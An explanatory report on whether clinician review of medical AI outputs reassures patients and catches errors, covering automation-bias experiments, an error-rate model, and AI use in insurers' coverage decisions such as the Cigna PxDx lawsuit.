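Review restored almost none of the loss in the online advice experiments by Reis and colleagues, but each participant in those experiments judged actual advice under a single label. Edwards's respondents read none of the documents and rated all three ways of writing them, which makes people likely to rate the reviewed version higher. The 74% is therefore better evidence of how much patients think review should matter than of how they would react to a reviewed document.

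As in Pew's poll, the reviewer was just "human", and could have been a medical writer at a drug company.

Respondents wanted human involvement even when they thought well of AI. Two-thirds (67%) agreed that AI "always produces accurate and appropriate text and images", and the same share said it was very important for people to be involved in developing and reviewing the documents, so at least a third gave both answers. Some may have agreed with whatever statement they saw, but others may want a person involved for reasons unrelated to errors.

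Of the 243 respondents with experience of clinical trials, 25.5% had a lot of trust in AI documents that nobody had reviewed, compared with 8.4% of those without it. The figures were 26.1% for people with high trust in drug companies and academic institutions and 3.3% for those with low trust, so experience of trials may not be the cause. Edwards and colleagues recruited from a paid online panel and conducted the survey only in English, which probably left out many European patients.

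### Why a human reviewer reassures

Workshops let patients explain what they think a reviewer adds, which surveys with fixed answers can't do. For *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (2025), Alves, Alhussein and colleagues held two online workshops in March 2024 with 11 people who had Parkinson's disease, a progressive movement disorder. The participants discussed AI that might estimate a person's risk of the disease or predict how it would progress.

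One participant was reassured to know that someone was supervising, because it meant "you're not being treated only by a machine". The same person thought AI would make diagnosis fairer, since an algorithm has no prejudices, so they didn't want supervision because they believed doctors were less biased. Another expected to trust AI's decisions more as they became more accurate, but said people tend to trust a human professional more than AI. Review might therefore matter less to the second patient as AI improves, but not necessarily to the first.

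A third participant worried about a false alarm, saying that being told there was a 75% chance of having Parkinson's could have disastrous and even fatal consequences for someone who feared their life was over. A reviewer could help by catching the error and by choosing how and when to give the news. A doctor in the separate clinician workshops said that trust comes from being able to explain why you chose one solution over another. Patients get no such explanation from final sign-off in a radiology department, even if the check is thorough.

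The study had eleven participants, so it can show that these reasons exist but not how common they are. Alves and colleagues recruited participants through the contacts of a project member with Parkinson's and required them to have a basic understanding of AI. They held the workshops to help design their own project's AI tools, and technical experts from the project joined the discussions, which may have made some participants more polite about AI.

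### When the doctor agrees with the AI

Many patients now consult AI before they see a doctor, and the doctor's opinion becomes a check on what the AI told them. To study this in China, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 people and surveyed 546 for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*. Everyone surveyed had used AI to interpret symptoms and had also seen a doctor or other health professional in the previous six months.

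People who reported more agreement between the AI and their doctors also trusted doctors more. Each additional point of agreement on a 5-point scale went with 0.15 points more trust (interval 0.07 to 0.23), after allowing for how good respondents thought the AI was and how well it helped them understand the doctor's reasoning. Each additional point for help with understanding went with 0.20 points more trust. One interviewee with stomach pain had suspected a virus, but both the AI and the doctor identified the patient's recent diet as the cause. The patient became more willing to accept the diagnosis and trusted the doctor more.

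The survey can't show that agreement caused the trust. People who already trust doctors may notice or remember more agreement, and Ding and Wang didn't adjust for age, health or other differences between respondents. The AI consultation and the doctor's visit didn't have to concern the same illness, so respondents were giving a general impression.

Many interviewees also hid their use of AI because they feared the doctor would take it as a sign of distrust, so their visits weren't clinician review in the usual sense. The doctor didn't know there was an AI output to check. Her agreement may be worth more for that reason, because if she reached the same diagnosis without seeing the AI's, the patient has two fairly independent opinions. Patients can make those opinions less independent by steering the conversation. One interviewee, whose dentist had recommended pulling a tooth, asked about irrigation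 because an AI had mentioned it, and the dentist agreed to try that first.

Disagreement between an AI and a doctor could lower a patient's trust in the doctor. An AI suggested that one interviewee's radiating pain might be shingles, but a doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. After a second doctor confirmed that shingles could cause such pain, and nobody found a breast problem, the patient trusted the first doctor less. This is one case, and the first doctor's caution may have been reasonable. But the patient's trust changed in response to evidence about the doctor's judgment, as warranted trust should.

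Ding and Wang's respondents described real medical visits, but none of these seven studies measured patients' trust, or whether they followed the advice, after a clinician had reviewed an AI output in their own care. Duong and colleagues call for research during real AI-supported care. A hospital where radiologists check AI readings of scans could tell a random half of these patients about the AI reading and the radiologist's check, then compare how many in each half came to their follow-up appointments. A third group, whose scans were read without AI, would allow a comparison with an unaided clinician.

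## How often clinician reviewers catch AI errors

Patients who feel reassured by a clinician's check assume the clinician finds the AI's mistakes. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians AI outputs with known errors and counting how many they miss. In such experiments, clinicians have avoided from a fifth to nearly two-thirds of the errors, depending on the task and their experience. Whether review at that level makes care safer depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often the reviewer makes a correct output wrong.

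### When review lowers the error rate

Suppose that a share e of the AI's outputs are wrong. The reviewer corrects a share d of the wrong outputs, but also changes a share f of the correct ones into wrong ones. Then:

error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Errors the reviewer misses make up e(1 − d) of all outputs, and errors she introduces make up (1 − e)f. In the table, a hypothetical reviewer corrects 60% of wrong outputs and introduces errors into 2% of correct ones.

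| AI error rate | Errors she misses | Errors she introduces | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The same reviewer halves the error rate of a poor AI but more than doubles that of a very good one. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, she corrects an average of 0.6 outputs in every 100 and makes about 2 correct ones wrong. Review lowers the error rate only if the AI's own error rate, e, is greater than f/(d + f), where d is the share of errors she corrects and f is the share of correct outputs she makes wrong. For this reviewer, that threshold is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%.

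The formula treats each output as either right or wrong and all errors as equally serious. A radiologist who recalls ten healthy women for more tests and finds one cancer that the AI missed has added a net nine errors by this count, though many patients would accept that trade. The formula also counts an error as corrected only if the reviewer replaces it with the right answer, so noticing a wrong diagnosis but choosing another wrong one doesn't count.

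A less realistic assumption is that d and f stay the same whatever the AI's error rate. A reviewer who rarely sees an error may stop looking for them, though she would then probably change fewer correct outputs too. The mix of cases could also affect d and f. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, if AI sorts mammograms so that one reading list contains more cancers than usual, radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they call a scan abnormal.

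The table compares reviewed AI only with AI alone, not with an unaided clinician. If the reviewer would get 8% of cases wrong without AI, then error rates of 3.9% and 2.4% are both improvements on her unaided work, even though her review raises the more accurate AI's error rate. Patients could therefore be right to prefer reviewed AI to an unaided clinician, but be better off still with the more accurate AI alone.

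### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias has several causes that can build on one another. Suppose a radiologist opens a mammogram that an AI has wrongly cleared. The AI's answer becomes her starting point, which psychologists call anchoring. She then looks for a reason to disagree with the AI instead of asking whether the patient has cancer.

When AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram showed no cancer, radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Their eyes also settled on these cases less often and for less time, so some of them probably missed cancers because they hardly looked, rather than because they saw something suspicious and deferred to the AI. Telling radiologists to think critically about the AI's answer may not help much if they never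 see the evidence against it.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, cites research in which people deferred to an algorithm more as its output became harder to verify. This is bad for patients, because the outputs that are hardest to verify are often the ones they most want a second opinion on.

Time pressure plausibly makes reviewers worse at catching AI errors. The registration of a 2025 trial, published by MedPath, lists busy clinics, long shifts and financial incentives to work fast as factors that can increase automation bias. It also lists diffusion of responsibility, in which each party relies on the other to be careful. The investigators gave these as reasons for running the trial, not as results.

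Vigilance also tends to fall as errors become rare, so in the formula, d falls along with e. A doctor who has read a hundred good drafts has learned that careful reading seldom turns up an error, so she is less alert when a bad one arrives. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and a bored reviewer corrects only 30% of its errors and spoils 0.5% of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is then about 0.7% plus 0.5%, or 1.2%, which is slightly worse than the AI alone.

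Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, overriding a correct output, which is often called algorithm aversion. This gets less attention, perhaps because overriding a machine looks like diligence. When the AI is usually right, reviewers have far more chances to override a correct output than to fix a wrong one. At an AI error rate of 1%, for example, a reviewer sees 99 correct outputs for every wrong one.

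### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

A German-led mammography experiment has become the standard example of automation bias in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. It suggested a category on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

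The last column below applies the formula to these results, with 30% of suggestions wrong (12 of 40).

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Overall error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Accepting every AI suggestion without looking at the mammograms would have given an error rate of 30%. The very experienced radiologists did barely better, and the others did worse, partly because they also miscategorized about a fifth of the mammograms with correct suggestions.

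These figures probably make review look worse than it is in practice. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that the AI system was simulated and that the results don't carry over directly to clinics. Requiring an exact BI-RADS category is also a strict test, since being one category off may not change the patient's care. The main comparison was between correct and incorrect AI suggestions, so it can't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged without a suggestion.

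In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some of the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

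The false marks badly misled beginners but apparently didn't mislead experts, though each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings. Even without AI, readers rated only about 6 in 10 of the scans as unremarkable. Testing the experts only with AI would have made it look like the cause of doubts they would have had anyway.

Dratsch and colleagues also found that more experienced radiologists were less swayed by false alarms. When the system suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists had an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 1.2 for very experienced ones. Neither result shows that experience protects as well when AI wrongly clears a scan, because then there is no mark to examine and dismiss.

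### Physicians checking a chatbot's diagnosis

Language model errors can still mislead physicians who have been trained in the models' weaknesses. A randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

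Physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases with flawed recommendations and 90.5% of cases without them.

These averages understate the harm because they include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, physicians put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the flawed cases. Even that figure may overstate how well they resisted bad advice, because some never consulted ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants did.

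All of the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. No group worked without ChatGPT, either. But the physicians had an average of more than 12 minutes per case, so they made these mistakes without the time pressure of a busy clinic.

A Spanish simulation suggests that automation bias explains only part of the agreement between doctors and an AI that is wrong. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested possible diagnoses, but the doctor could see them in only some of the consultations.

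When doctors could see the AI assistant's wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. When the wrong suggestion was hidden, their diagnosis still matched it 38.8% of the time, because doctors and the AI often made the same mistake independently. Automation bias could explain only the 17-point difference, which may be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, interval 0.89 to 5.19). Counting every accepted error as automation bias is therefore likely to exaggerate the bias, although the error is equally bad for the patient either way.

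The doctors still did better overall with the assistant, including the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without. Consultations took 10.7% longer with AI. A clinician can therefore follow some bad advice and still diagnose more accurately overall. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the doctors working without AI weren't allowed to look anything up, and one of the three researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

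### Messages with planted errors

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the experiment closest to everyday clinician review. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which the doctors could edit before "sending." Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of these, and only one doctor fixed all four.

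Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a misspelled medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. Ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, can kill a child within days if untreated. Only 5 of the 20 doctors caught the ketoacidosis error.

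For each error, between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the message but left in a mistake that could hurt the patient. These doctors were evidently reading and working on the draft, so hospitals can't treat edits as proof of a careful check.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the drafts without errors had made the doctors less watchful. That may be right, but 14 good drafts gave them little time to become so. In a clinic, where a doctor might see hundreds of sound drafts between dangerous ones, the effect could be considerably larger. But doctors may also take more care with real patients, whom they know and are responsible for.

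A reviewer can spot the misspelled medicine by reading the draft closely, but to catch the missed ketoacidosis, the doctor has to go back to the parent's message and work out what is wrong with the child, which is most of the work the draft was meant to save.

### More trust in an AI that displays its sources

Many newer systems display their sources to make checking easier. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects physicians' trust. An agentic AI can use tools, such as a medical guideline search or a clinical calculator, while it works on an answer. Three physicians judged answers from OpenAI's o3 with its tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. The 315 cases all included images and came from medical exams, textbooks and similar sources.

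The physicians preferred the agentic version's reasoning in 84% of all cases and 90% of treatment cases. When they ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, they put the agentic one first in 49% of cases, compared with 32% for o3 without tools and 19% for GPT-4o. But the agentic answers were correct in only 34.9% of cases.

Yan and colleagues counted an answer as trusted if the physician ranked it first. Physicians trusted 23.9% of the agentic AI's wrong answers, compared with 27.4% of those from o3 without tools. They distrusted 4.6% of the agentic AI's correct answers, compared with 52.9% of o3's. Displaying the tools' work therefore seems to have greatly reduced algorithm aversion (distrust of correct answers) but barely reduced over-reliance (trust in wrong ones).

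But the ranking method makes both rates hard to interpret. Physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even if all were wrong, so a physician who would have rejected all three was still counted as trusting one. Ranking at random would have put a third of the wrong answers first. The 23.9% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of errors a reviewer would miss in a clinic.

The physicians could reject both sets of reasoning, but they preferred the agentic AI's in 265 cases, although its answer was correct in only about 110. In at least 155 cases, or half of the total, they therefore preferred its reasoning even though its answer was wrong. The most common reason they gave for their preference (45%) was that the AI had cited literature or guidelines. But in 15 of the 50 cases in which physicians rejected the agentic AI's reasoning, it had found evidence and misapplied it.

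Yan and colleagues collected the answers in June 2025, and newer models are more accurate. Physicians reviewing a newer model's answers would have fewer errors to catch, but they wouldn't necessarily be better at catching the ones that remain.

### How clinicians describe their own checking

Clinicians say they check AI carefully. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11. An emergency physician described the right attitude as "trust, but verify". A nurse who trusted AI "only 50%" reported going through the reasoning again each time. In the survey, 79% agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk, and 47% agreed that AI gives reliable insights.

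This is hard to reconcile with the finding that doctors missed two-thirds of the errors in patient messages. The Emory clinicians may be more careful because a mistake in intensive care can kill within minutes. But only 22 of the 57 had used AI in clinical practice, and the interviews used mock alerts, so most of them were describing what they expected to do. People also tend to see a bias in others before themselves. One intensive care physician worried about automation bias in "people treating what AI says as golden".

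The survey also suggests that clinicians might check AI least when patients are stable. Three-quarters would trust its recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, compared with 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care. If they check in proportion to their distrust, most of the errors they miss will be in the care of stable patients. Each error is likely to do less immediate harm, but staff watch these patients less closely and may take longer to notice a problem.

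Eight of the 11 interviewees preferred an alert that didn't mention AI. Some were tired of the term, and one nurse said that seeing it on everything could trigger trust issues. A hospital that drops the label might get more clinicians to follow its alerts, but they would lose a cue about what kind of mistake to look for. The mock alerts also differed in several other ways, so the label alone may not explain the preference.

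Review also depends on skills that clinicians could lose. One intensive care physician at Emory said that his generation had already lost some skill at examining patients, and that later generations had lost more. Reviewers who train with AI from the start may catch fewer errors than today's experienced radiologists do.

### Records from clinical use

Hospitals that use AI drafts can easily record how long clinicians spend on them and how much they change. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, New York University researchers found that a draft saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. If that is 7% of the usual time, a reply normally takes nearly five minutes, and clinicians who used a draft still spent about four and a half, much longer than it takes to send a draft unread. But this is an average, and it could combine long replies that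 clinicians checked thoroughly with short ones they didn't check at all.

Editing AI drafts may take up the time they save. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* describes how a team led by Dartmouth researchers analyzed more than 146,000 primary care conversations and concluded in 2026 that AI drafts could add editing work in some cases. One of the researchers, Sarah Preum, said that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". A hurried reader is also most likely to approve a draft containing a clinical mistake when the draft is fluent.

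*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that researchers often measured clinicians' edits to AI drafts by how much of the text changed. This measure can't distinguish a friendlier greeting from a corrected dose. Biro's study shows that doctors can edit a message and still send the error.

The evidence on medical notes is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who dictated a note or sat through the appointment can check the draft against her memory, which she can't do with an AI's reading of a scan. But the review warns that reviewers may struggle to notice omissions in notes, since nothing on the page draws attention to them.

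The table applies the formula to these catch rates. The last column shows the AI error rate above which review reduces errors, assuming that reviewers introduce errors into 2% of correct outputs. The 2% is an invented figure.

| Task | Reviewers | Share of errors corrected | Review helps if the AI is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 9% |
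| Replying to patients | Primary care doctors | 33% | 6% |
| Grading mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 4% |
| Diagnosing written cases | AI-trained physicians | about 62% | 3% |
| Correcting notes from speech recognition | Human reviewers | about 88% | 2% |

How often reviewers change correct outputs to wrong ones matters as much as how often they catch errors. If the primary care doctors did this to only 0.5% of correct outputs, instead of 2%, their review would reduce errors whenever the AI was wrong more than 1.5% of the time, instead of 6%. If they did it to a fifth of correct outputs, as the radiologists in the mammography experiment apparently did, review would help only when the AI was wrong very often. Few of these studies measured how often reviewers change correct outputs, so they don't show whether review makes a good AI better or worse.

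### Asking for the clinician's answer first

Sequential review, which raised trust in the German eye clinic experiments, also directly addresses anchoring, because the radiologist forms her own answer before seeing the AI's. She would have to search the whole image at least once to do so. In the Spanish simulation, doctors agreed with the AI's wrong suggestions 17 points less often when they couldn't see them, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy might be at stake. Sequential review would probably prevent only some of that agreement, because the doctor eventually sees the suggestion and can still abandon a correct answer for it.

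Sequential review, unlike concurrent review, also lets the software save the radiologist's answer both before and after she sees the AI's. The hospital can later compare both answers with the true diagnosis and count how often she changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and how often she corrected a wrong one. Sequential review takes more reading time.

### Displaying doubt and reasons

A randomized trial supports warning physicians about doubtful AI answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested 72 AI-trained physicians on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Their diagnostic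 reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of physicians who saw only the recommendations (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The gain is about half the 14-point loss that flawed advice caused in the Pakistani trial, but the two trials involved different AI models and physicians, so the warnings didn't necessarily reverse half of that loss. The physicians saw the general and case-specific information together, so the trial can't show which kind helped.

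A more serious limitation is that the traffic light was based on the average rating of three other language models. Those models may have easily detected the errors that researchers inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but ChatGPT's own errors could be ones that the other models would also make. They would then rate the wrong answer highly, and a green light might make the physician even less likely to question it. The trial needs to be repeated with errors that the AI made by itself.

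The format of an AI's explanation can affect whether clinicians catch its errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and CT or MRI images. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that the radiologists improved most when the model set out its reasoning step by step, and were more likely to follow incorrect advice when it listed several possible diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning gives the reader specific claims to check against the image, while a list of diagnoses may look thorough even if it omits the right one.

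Other research is less encouraging. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, who were less accurate when given incorrect AI advice than when working without AI. Dratsch, in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, proposes showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. The traffic-light trial gives some support to showing probabilities, while the Pakistani physicians' mistakes show that teaching alone isn't enough.

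### Planted test cases

A hospital could measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors in their normal work, as Biro and colleagues did in a simulation. A hospital can plant 50 errors in a few weeks. Finding 50 natural errors would take much longer, because somebody would have to recheck about 5,000 outputs if the AI is wrong 1% of the time. If reviewers caught 60% of the 50 planted errors, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, or about 7 points with 200 planted errors. That is precise enough to tell whether reviewers are checking thoroughly or approving outputs with little scrutiny, but not to rank individual doctors.

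Planted errors could also keep reviewers alert, because reviewers would see errors more often than the AI alone produces them. But more suspicious reviewers might also change more correct outputs. A hospital would need to track both how often reviewers catch errors and how often they change correct outputs, and to make sure no planted error reached a patient. The planted errors would also have to resemble the AI's real ones, because a reviewer who learns to spot misspelled medicines may still miss a child with ketoacidosis.

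### Limiting the workload

Thorough checking takes time that hospitals seldom set aside for it. In the simulations in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that comes to an hour and a half. Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors may be so overextended that they adopt any technology that promises relief, despite the risks. In their study, 80% of the doctors said the drafts reduced their mental workload, but this may partly be because they skipped thinking they should have done.

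Limiting the number of outputs per reviewer would probably reduce fatigue. It wouldn't remove automation bias, judging by the Pakistani physicians, who showed it despite having plenty of time. Researchers could test the effect of a limit directly by randomly assigning reviewers different numbers of drafts per hour, with the same planted errors in each group.

Hospitals could also reduce the workload by having clinicians review only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose the invented AI that errs 1% of the time can flag a doubtful tenth of its outputs, of which 8% are wrong. If the reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs checked only the flagged tenth, the overall error rate would fall to about 0.7%. Checking everything would raise it to 2.4%. If the AI can flag doubtful outputs this well, leaving the other 90% without clinician review is safer than reviewing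 everything, though the polls suggest that very few patients would accept it.

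## How AI and clinician review work in insurance coverage decisions

American insurers usually need a clinician's approval before they can refuse care as medically unnecessary. Most rules requiring this approval specify who must decide, but not how closely that person must examine the case. Patients in two lawsuits against large insurers say that software in effect made decisions that belonged to doctors.

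An insurer's reviewer is in a different position from a radiologist who checks an AI's reading of a scan. The reviewer usually works for the company that must pay if she approves the request, and she has not met the patient. This may partly explain why so many adults in the Pew survey rejected AI claim decisions even with human review.

### One request, from the doctor to the appeal

Suppose an 80-year-old woman with a broken hip is ready to leave hospital. She belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the federal Medicare insurance programme for older and disabled people. Her doctor recommends three weeks of rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility, and the plan requires prior authorization. The last column of the table follows the Medicare Advantage rules.

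| Step | What happens | Where AI may act | Must a clinician act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Hospital staff send the insurer a summary of her condition | Finding records, drafting the explanation | Her doctor recommends the care |
| First check | The insurer compares the request with its coverage rules | Approving clear cases, predicting how long a stay she needs | No, if the insurer approves |
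| Review | The insurer's nurses or doctors examine doubtful requests | Summarising the file, recommending an answer | Yes, before a denial on medical grounds |
| Denial | The insurer sends a letter giving its reasons | Drafting the letter | No |
| Call between doctors | Her doctor argues the case with a doctor at the insurer | Preparing the arguments | Yes, on both sides |
| Appeal | She asks the plan, and then outside reviewers, to reverse the denial | Predicting the chance of success, drafting the appeal | Yes, when the plan reconsiders a medical denial |

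A coverage request may lack important information before any AI or reviewer at the insurer sees it. Insurers can't directly access patients' medical records, so they rely on summaries that non-clinical staff often prepare, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). If the summary omits that a patient lives alone up two flights of stairs, neither the software nor the reviewer can take it into account. Tools used to assess when a patient can safely leave rehabilitation rarely have data on the help available at home.

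The call between doctors, known as a peer-to-peer review, is often the first time someone who has examined the patient speaks to someone who can change the decision. If the decision stands, the patient can appeal. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains that a patient whose insurer stops paying for a nursing stay instead appeals first to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews such decisions. She can then ask the same body to reconsider, and after that appeal to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. During the appeals, she has to pay for the care or go without it.

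In insurance coverage decisions, clinicians have to review denials but not approvals. A radiologist can turn a correct AI reading of a scan into a wrong one, whereas a reviewer who sees only proposed denials can either uphold the denial or approve the care. Even a mediocre reviewer is therefore better for the patient than none, aside from any delay and the risk that a doctor's name on a wrong denial discourages her from appealing. Denials aren't always bad for patients, since prior authorization also stops some treatments that wouldn't help them.

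### How many insurers use AI

The usual figure for insurers' use of AI, 84%, comes from a 2024 survey of 93 large health insurers in 16 states by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state insurance regulators. The figure counts any insurer that used AI for some operational purpose. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* lists disease management programmes among those purposes. Such a programme might remind people with diabetes to have their eyes checked, but it doesn't deny coverage.

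The shares for coverage decisions are lower. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that 37% of insurers used AI for prior authorization, 44% for deciding claims and 56% for utilization management, broadly defined. These figures don't measure how often the AI recommended a denial or how often a reviewer disagreed with it.

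Fewer than a quarter of the insurers told doctors and hospitals when they had used AI, and only half had a process for deciding when to tell patients. The doctor of the woman with the broken hip may therefore speak to the insurer without knowing that an algorithm suggested nine days instead of 21. The doctor would then argue about the patient's hip, when it might have been more effective to ask what information the algorithm lacked.

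### What AI could improve, and what it could make worse

Mello and three colleagues at Stanford set out both sides in a January 2026 *Health Affairs* article, which their policy brief summarises. They draw partly on their own ethical assessments of AI tools at Stanford's hospitals. Those tools are for hospitals and doctors, so the researchers have less direct knowledge of insurers' tools.

A persuasive argument for AI in coverage decisions is that it could speed up approvals. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests between 2019 and 2023, so most patients wait for a request that ends up approved. Software that automatically approved the obvious cases in seconds would spare patients that wait and leave the insurer's clinicians more time for the rest. AI could also help hospital staff send complete requests, which would prevent denials caused by missing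 paperwork. After a denial, it could draft the appeal and make the insurer's letter easier to understand.

The main risk Mello and colleagues describe is a "toothless human-in-the-loop". The law requires many plans to have a medical professional review every denial, but reviewers may lack the time, expertise or incentive to disagree with the software. Some insurers may press them to follow its recommendations closely to save money. Mello and colleagues present these as concerns rather than measured effects, and say there is little concrete evidence on how well the tools work in insurance.

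They are especially worried about AI that assembles the evidence for the reviewer. A summary can give her a preconceived idea of the right answer, a form of the automation bias that experiments have found in radiologists and family doctors. It can also leave out evidence, such as a physiotherapist's note about a second fall, and even a conscientious reviewer has no way to notice the omission if she reads only the summary.

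Mello and colleagues therefore propose that insurers attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses the complex ones without seeing an AI-written summary or a recommended denial. This goes further than sequential review, because the clinician would never see the AI's recommendation. They accept that it would give up some of the time AI saves.

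Another risk is that an AI trained on an insurer's past decisions learns to repeat them, including the wrong ones. It could match those decisions perfectly in tests and still refuse everyone the insurer would have wrongly refused. In KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, by Norman and Tahir, Mello warns that AI could "at least replicate a bad human system". Tools that predict which appeals will succeed have a similar problem. If an insurer has usually rejected a certain kind of appeal, the tool will predict more rejections, and the insurer will have less reason to reconsider.

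Insurers could settle some of these questions by publishing how often their reviewers overrule the software, and in which direction. Mello told Stanford Health Policy that insurers complain of being wrongly vilified but haven't shared the information that would support that complaint.

### Cigna and the one-second denial

The suit against Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, concerns doctors signing off on claim denials without reviewing the claims. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks whether Cigna covers a procedure for the diagnosis on the claim. The patients' complaint alleges that PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

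Nobody can read a medical record in a second. If the allegation is true, doctors approved every denial without looking at the patient's case. The denials would still have met a rule that only required a doctor to make the decision.

Cigna says PxDx is not AI, and that it matches billing codes for common, inexpensive procedures and speeds up payment to doctors. Cigna also points out that the check comes after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. That is a fair distinction, but if the insurer refuses the claim, the patient may still get the bill. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters less than it seems, because a doctor can approve any software's list without reading it.

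A quick review can be enough only where the coverage rule leaves nothing to judge. If a plan covers a blood test for three diagnoses and the claim names a fourth, a doctor might reach the same answer in a second as in ten minutes. But someone has to look at the patient's record when the question is whether that patient needed the test.

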